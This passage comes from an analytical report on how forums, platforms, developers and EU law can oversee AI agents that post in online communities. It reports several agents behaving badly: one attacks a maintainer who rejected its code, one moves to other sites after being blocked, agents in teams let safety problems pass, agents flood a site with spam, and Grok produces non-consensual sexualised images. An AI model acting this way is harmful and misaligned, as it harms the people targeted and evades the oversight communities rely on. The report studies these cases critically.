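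Reporting depended far more on the model than on the auditor. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the peer in at least 90% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 87%, while no other model did so in more than 20%. Confrontation was rare partly because of the order not to discuss tasks, but human bystanders also prefer reporting privately to objecting publicly. A community that allows agents could benefit from their reports about other agents, but it would need to know which models they run on.

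### Warnings between agents on Moltbook

Moltbook provides less controlled evidence on whether agents enforce rules on one another. In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) examined 39,026 posts and 5,712 comments. They classed 18.4% of the posts as likely to prompt an action, based on words such as "run", "should" or "how to". Comments on these posts were more likely than comments on others to include a warning, such as "unsafe" or "don't do this".

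The method can't distinguish dangerous instructions from harmless ones. A post that recommends a good book with the word "should" would count as likely to prompt action, and a comment that calls something other than the instruction "risky" would count as a warning. Instructions on Moltbook may also deal with security more often than other posts do, which would bring words like "unsafe" into the replies even when no one was giving a warning. Manik and Wang also did not know whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

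Stronger evidence of objections comes from February 2026, when agents flooded Moltbook with machine-readable messages for trading a token called mbc-20. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found 356,389 of these spam messages on 9 February alone, 96% of that day's posts. In communities unrelated to such tokens, they found 886 posts that discussed the spam in ordinary language, 305 of which complained about it. Some complaints came from communities that the spam had not reached.

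This qualifies the finding in *Form Without Function* that agents on the site showed no sign of enforcing norms, since some did object to spam. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 of the nearly 600,000 spam messages, and the study does not show that the complaints reduced the spam. They probably reached few of those responsible, because agents on Moltbook rarely returned to a discussion after a challenge.

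Feng and colleagues also report that agents, especially popular ones, posted more after their most successful post. If votes encourage agents, a community could discourage them by withholding votes. However, the researchers measured what share of an agent's posts came after its most successful one, so an agent that happened to succeed early would seem to have responded to the votes even if its posting rate never changed.

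It is also unclear how many of these warnings and complaints came from agents acting on their own. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study which estimated that people posing as agents produced 54% of Moltbook's activity, and Gizmodo describes most of the site's content as at least human-directed. But Manik and Wang treat everything on the site as the work of autonomous agents. Some of the apparent norm enforcement may therefore be people expressing disapproval through agents' accounts.

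### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents that would object to a problem when alone may let it pass in a group. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) examined why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference in safety came from diffusion of responsibility, as in the seizure experiment. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored or deflected problems.

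Letting the agents chat or criticise each other's work did not reliably help. Safety improved when the researchers named one agent as safety lead or had a coordinating agent publish a safety specification. This supports assigning a particular volunteer to check a new account's first answers. It also suggests that an operator who runs several agents on a forum should make one of them responsible for the others' mistakes, since a warning to the whole group may lead none of them to act. The suggestion about operators is an inference, because the agents in the study worked for the same user and outsiders had not sanctioned them.

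### Stopping an agent, changing it or moving it elsewhere

To stop a particular act, a community can rely mostly on measures it controls. Matplotlib's maintainers kept the code out by closing the proposal, and Wikipedia's editors ended TomWikiAssist's contributions by blocking it and closing its talk page. These measures worked without the agent's cooperation. The refusal string was less dependable because the operator could remove the weakness it relied on.

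Changing what an agent does later is harder, and the evidence is thinner.

| Sanction | Effect on the act itself | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asking or objecting | Did not stop it reliably | TomWikiAssist disclosed that it was an agent; MJ Rathbun apologised but left the attack online |
| Rejecting a contribution | Stopped it | MJ Rathbun attacked the maintainer and proposed code to other projects |
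| Blocking an account | Stopped it on that site | TomWikiAssist moved to its blog and Moltbook; nobody knows what HermeneuticMind's operator did next |
| Publicity | Took about six days to produce a shutdown | One operator deleted the agent; the other dismissed the objections |

Moving an agent elsewhere may protect one community without reducing the total harm. Suppose the radio forum's agent also posts on nine other forums and gives one dangerous answer a week on each of the ten. A ban from the radio forum cuts the total from ten a week to nine. If the operator then sends the agent to a new forum, the total goes back to ten. An instruction that halves the agent's mistakes everywhere would cut the total to five, though the radio forum would still get one dangerous answer every two weeks.

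The operator is therefore the most useful target, and the agent may be the only way to reach them. MJ Rathbun's operator learned of the bad reaction because the agent reported it. When the radio forum's moderators ban a suspected agent, they could address the notice to whoever runs it, describe the missing safety warning in one sentence, and ask the agent to forward it. Some agents will never read the notice and some operators will ignore it, so the moderators should impose the ban anyway.

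## What communities need from platforms, developers and law

The radio forum's moderators can ban an agent's account within minutes, but they can't read its logs, find its operator, retrain its model or see what it posts on other sites. Those powers belong to the operator, the model's developer and the companies that run large platforms. Even on Reddit, volunteer moderators see much less than the company does. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026), written by a former moderator, describes how a fault about five years ago exposed notes from the site's spam filter. The note on one comment listed the account's age, internet provider, email service and browser. Moderators would normally have seen only that the filter had removed the comment.

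### Harms that no single community can see

Suppose an agent answers 50 questions on each of 200 repair forums, and one answer in 500 is dangerous. It will give about 20 dangerous answers. About 181 of the forums will get none, 18 will get one, and one will get two or more. Members of those 18 forums may correct the answer and reasonably treat it as a slip. Only somebody with access to all 10,000 answers, such as the operator, could tell that the agent keeps making the same kind of mistake.

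Hidden advertising can be even harder to spot, because each post may be harmless by itself. An operator could have agents recommend the same soldering iron once on every forum. In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh looked for this kind of promotion in 51,129 comments from six subreddits about knives. For one brand, 5% of accounts wrote 31% of the mentions in threads where people asked what to buy, where chance would predict 8%. Vijeh then read those accounts' full Reddit histories, which covered 66 subreddits, and still couldn't tell whether anyone had paid for the mentions. The accounts were as old and as varied as those in a comparison group, and may belong to enthusiasts.

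### Labels and human checks on Reddit

On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced labels for automated accounts and checks on accounts it suspects of being automated. Since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the profile of a permitted automated account has carried the label "Developer Platform App" if its developer built it with Reddit's own tools, and "App" otherwise. Members therefore don't have to guess whether a labelled account is automated. Developers can register their accounts, and Reddit also notifies accounts it has identified as automated.

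An operator who wants to deceive people won't register. If an unlabelled account seems automated, Reddit may ask for proof that a person is behind it, and may restrict the account if it gets none. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that such requests will be rare and will rely at first on Face ID and passkeys. A passkey is a login credential that the owner of a phone or computer unlocks, often with a face or fingerprint. PPC Land (2026) points out that a passkey can't show whether one person controls several accounts. It also can't show who writes the next post, so an operator could pass the check in seconds and let the agent carry on.

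Reddit is considering stronger checks, such as World ID, which uses biometrics to confirm that someone is a unique person without asking for a name. Several users said they would leave if Reddit required identity checks. People who post about addiction or abuse have particular reason to worry, even if Reddit keeps its promise never to hold their real names.

Reddit also plans to use members' comments calling an account a bot as evidence when it decides which accounts to check. This would let members' informal oversight influence checks that they can't carry out themselves. But a group could also use such comments to harass people whose opinions it dislikes, and Reddit's announcement described no specific safeguards against this, according to PPC Land.

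Little evidence yet shows what the measures have achieved. Reddit says it removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but it was already doing so before March. In July, Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (2026) reported that the company's AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. Neither figure shows how many undisclosed agents remain or how many people have wrongly failed a check. In November, Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026) found upvotes on sale for two cents each. The price suggests that fake votes are still easy to buy, though it doesn't show how many survive Reddit's filters.

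These measures also leave many decisions to communities. Reddit has no site-wide restriction on AI-written text posted by a person, so each subreddit has to set and enforce its own rule. Other platforms' guidance is mostly about content. In mid-2025, Gao and colleagues found that just over two-thirds of 40 popular platforms explained how they governed AI-generated content, mostly by applying their existing rules or requiring disclosure. An independent radio forum that runs its own software gets none of this help and has to build or buy any tools itself.

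### Identifiers that lead to an operator

Members can see from a label that an account is a machine, but they can't see who operates it. If every agent carried an identifier linked to its operator, moderators could get a complaint to the right person and recognise the same operator under a new account name. They wouldn't need to know who the operator was, because a registrar could hold the operator's name, forward complaints and reveal the name only to a court.

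Wikipedia's approved bots already name their operators, and X requires a verified phone number from anyone who runs an AI writer for Community Notes. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) suggest a broader, optional way for agents to identify themselves. They could use the digital wallets that the European Union is developing to hold official credentials, which could verify an agent's identity and what it has permission to do.

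Identifiers would help most with operators who are careless but willing to be found. For example, an identifier might have led Wikipedia's editors to TomWikiAssist's operator sooner. An operator who wants to hide can leave the identifier out or use somebody else's, so a forum would still have to recognise unidentified agents.

### The legal duty to disclose

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required certain AI systems to be identified as AI. The duty that matters most to forums is in Article 50(1) and falls on providers, who supply AI systems under their own name. They must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. An agent's operator is usually its deployer under the Act, meaning the person or organisation that uses the system under their own authority.

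The Commission's guidelines apply this to agents, which must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. Providers must also design agents to disclose this when somebody asks. It isn't enough to put a line in the terms of service, use a vague word such as "assistant", or add a hidden mark that only software can read. The guidelines specifically include bots on social networks and coding agents that interact with people. If a provider can't predict whether an agent will interact with people, the provider must build in disclosure for every situation where that is reasonably likely.

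On the radio forum, this would let a suspicious member ask the account whether it is an AI agent and expect a truthful answer. If the answer was false, she could complain to a national authority, which can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for small companies, whichever is lower). But the duty has gaps, as these cases show.

| Case | Likely position under Article 50(1) |
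|---|---|
| An agent answers questions on a forum by itself | Its provider must have designed it to disclose |
| A person pastes in a chatbot's answer | No duty, because the AI isn't interacting directly with readers |
| A hobbyist deletes the instruction to disclose | The provider keeps its duty, but the hobbyist may have none |
| Researchers run an undisclosed agent solely for a study | Possibly exempt, though ethics rules still apply |
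| An agent votes but never posts | Unclear |
| A forum hosts an undisclosed agent's posts | No duty on the forum, though the guidelines encourage it to keep any labels |

Hobbyists are the most awkward case. Volunteers have had trouble with agents that individuals ran as experiments, but the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's duties. A hobbyist who builds an agent might count as its provider instead, but that is less clear. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems but not to open-source components that aren't complete AI systems. If an open-source program for running agents counts only as a component, its makers may have no duty to build in disclosure.

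Fake votes, which helped to ruin Digg, are also a problem. GovAI's *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50*, published before the guidelines, warned that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion, and found it unclear whether the Act covered them. The guidelines define interaction as a two-way exchange with a conversational or responsive character, and a vote doesn't fit that definition well.

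The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. An amending law in July 2026 gave providers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the delay did not apply to the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. That duty is only four months old, so it is too early to judge whether it has made undisclosed agents less common.

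### Shared records of incidents

If the 200 repair forums kept a common record of dangerous answers, its readers could spot the pattern that each forum misses. Hugging Face and OpenAI likewise traced the 2026 break-in only after connecting their separate investigations. The record would still be incomplete. If members respond to each dangerous answer 39% of the time, as in the earlier example, and always file an entry when they do, it would include about eight of the agent's 20 mistakes. Unless the agent used the same name everywhere or carried an identifier, readers might think those entries described eight different accounts.

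Public records of AI failures exist, including the AI Incident Database, which has collected reports of harm since 2020. The database relies heavily on news coverage, and journalists are unlikely to cover a failure such as a missing capacitor warning.

Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one forum wrongly accuses someone of being an agent, 199 others could refuse to let them join. To limit this, an entry could quote the post, describe what was wrong with it, say that an agent wrote it only if there is good evidence, and include the accused person's reply. But writing such an entry takes longer than clicking "ban", and the forums with the most incidents may struggle to find the time.

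### Getting a complaint to the developer

A model's developer, unlike the operator, can change how the model behaves for every customer. It can also cut off an operator who misuses the model. But a forum member usually doesn't know which company to contact, because a post doesn't reveal which model wrote it. A developer could reduce this problem by accepting the text of a suspicious post and searching its own logs for a match. It could then warn the operator without telling the forum who the operator is.

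This wouldn't work for a model that an operator runs on their own computer, since the developer has no logs and can't cut off access. It would work only partly for agents that switch between several companies' models, as the one that attacked the matplotlib maintainer did.

A company also needs a reason to act on the reports it receives. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) cites an earlier audit of X in which researchers reported sexual images as non-consensual, and X removed none of them in three weeks. When the researchers used copyright complaints instead, X removed the images quickly, probably because US law protects platforms from copyright claims only if they take material down promptly after a complaint. A reporting tool may therefore achieve little if the company loses nothing by ignoring reports.

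### What changed Grok

The controversy over Grok in January 2026 is a useful test of whether user complaints can change an AI system. Grok is xAI's chatbot, and it posts public replies on X when users tag it, which gives it less independence than TomWikiAssist had. But xAI owned X, so anyone who objected to a reply knew who was responsible. If complaints alone were enough, they should have worked here.

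In May 2025, the researcher Koltai noted that Grok would produce sexually explicit images when users asked it to take off a woman's clothes (Michigan Public, 2026). xAI nevertheless introduced image editing on X in December. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced millions of sexualised images of real people, including children, over the following weeks (cited in Fontana et al.).

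X moved faster once governments became involved. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. X first warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it, then limited image creation to paying subscribers. The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes* reports that the prime minister's office said the limit proved X could act quickly when it wanted to. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

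By 15 January, X had announced that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. However, Taylor Wessing (2026), another law firm, cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still make some of these images that morning.

Fontana and colleagues then measured how often Grok still produced sexualised images of real people after the restrictions. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026 and examined 50,041 in which it had made an image. They used a model to find likely cases and had a person check each one. In 1,526 conversations (3.05%), a user had asked for such an image and Grok had produced it. In 57 of these, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented; excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%. Cases continued throughout the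 five weeks, but there is no comparable figure for early January to show how much the restrictions had reduced them.

The requests were also concentrated, with the nine most active of the 839 users accounting for 20.3% of the 1,526 cases. X could have dealt with about a fifth of the cases by blocking those nine accounts from using the tool. Other users could see the public requests but could not stop anyone from making them.

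Complaints probably mattered mainly because journalists and regulators took them up. Koltai's warning came about eight months before the restrictions, whereas X imposed its first limit days after Ofcom's letter. Press coverage, government bans and the threat of fines all came at almost the same time, so it isn't possible to tell which of them made the difference. Residents' complaints about honking Waymo cars also drew press coverage, but Waymo had an easy fix and little reason to resist it. The EU has since prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, in July 2026 amendments reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). According to AKOS, the new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026.

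### What oversight costs volunteers

Every support described so far relies on somebody noticing a problem and reporting it, and in most communities that person is unpaid. In the best-known estimate of this work, Li, Hecht and Chancellor used moderators' private activity logs to calculate that Reddit's volunteers worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At about $20 an hour, the typical US rate for similar paid work, that is worth at least $3.4 million a year. The estimate dates from before AI agents were posting.

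AI-generated reports have added to the work of the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data. From 2019, curl paid people who found security flaws in it. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in 2025 that each report took up at least half an hour for three or four people. More than 15% of reports had described a real flaw in earlier years, but fewer than 5% did in 2025, as AI-generated reports became common. If a report takes 1.5 hours of volunteers' time, the time needed to find one real flaw rose from about ten hours to at least 30.

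Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive for sending worthless reports. This also ended payments to people who found real flaws. In April, Stenberg said that curl was getting fewer worthless reports but more reports overall, many of them very good, and that he was spending hours a day on them. AI tools had improved in the meantime, so ending the rewards may not explain the better quality. Good contributions from AI also need somebody to read them.

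Communities differ greatly in how much of this work they can handle. The r/science community had 1,200 moderators in 2016, while a hobby forum may have two and a small code project only one maintainer. Software can do part of the work, but at three cents a post, checking 1,000 posts a day for AI-written text would cost about $11,000 a year. The tools may also work less well in less common languages.

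Some of the communities with the fewest people may also have the most at stake. In a recovery group, for example, a moderator has to judge whether a reply could harm someone in distress, and few volunteers are trained to do that. Chicago's poorest neighbourhoods similarly tended to have the least collective efficacy. If platforms offer the same tools to every community, those that already have enough moderators will probably make the best use of them. Offering paid help to communities that ask for it would do more for the rest.

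### Dividing the work

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how people share resources that anyone could overuse, such as pastures in the Swiss Alps and irrigation canals in Spain. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight features of arrangements that had lasted for generations, many without private owners or direct state control. A 2010 review of 91 later studies, by Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, largely supported her list. Four of the features suggest how communities and outside bodies could divide oversight of AI agents.

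| Ostrom's principle | What the community can do | What it needs from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that suit local conditions | Decide whether agents may post and what they must check | A general duty to disclose, which communities can add to |
| Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Judge whether an answer is safe, true or welcome | Detection of linked accounts, using data that only platforms have |
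| Graduated sanctions | Correct, warn, restrict and ban | Action against the operator, and changes to the model when many communities report the same fault |
| Outside recognition of the right to self-govern | Publish its rules and keep records of its decisions | Respect for its bans, and replies to its complaints by a deadline |

Ostrom's principles fit AI agents imperfectly. Farmers who share a canal depend on it and will meet again next season, so a small fine and some embarrassment may be enough to restrain them. An agent's operator may have no such ties to the radio forum. For agents, it makes more sense to escalate by changing the target. The forum could correct the post, then ban the account, then contact the operator, and finally complain to the developer or a regulator. Each step after the ban requires help from outside the forum.

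Outside support could strengthen local control. Members who know a platform will act on a ban have more reason to report a problem. Costello and colleagues found no sign that visible enforcement by administrators makes people less willing to step in themselves. Ostrom found that local arrangements were fragile when governments refused to recognise them.

Support can also become a way to pass work to people who aren't paid for it. When Reddit uses members' accusations to decide which accounts to check, those members do part of its detection work for free. Novaknown puts the company's revenue at $895 million for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Reddit takes less than nine hours to bring in $3.4 million, the estimated value of a year of moderators' work in 2020. X's first response to the Grok images similarly put the responsibility on the users who requested them and left the tool available.

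Paying volunteer moderators wouldn't necessarily solve the problem of companies relying on them to oversee AI agents. Some would rather be accountable to their community than to a company, and a salary could change which rules they are willing to enforce. It would be better to require companies to act even when no volunteer has complained, for example by searching for linked accounts and testing their own models for known faults. Platforms could also publish how many hours moderators spend on suspected agents before and after introducing a new tool. If the hours rise while the company's own costs fall, the tool has probably shifted work to volunteers.
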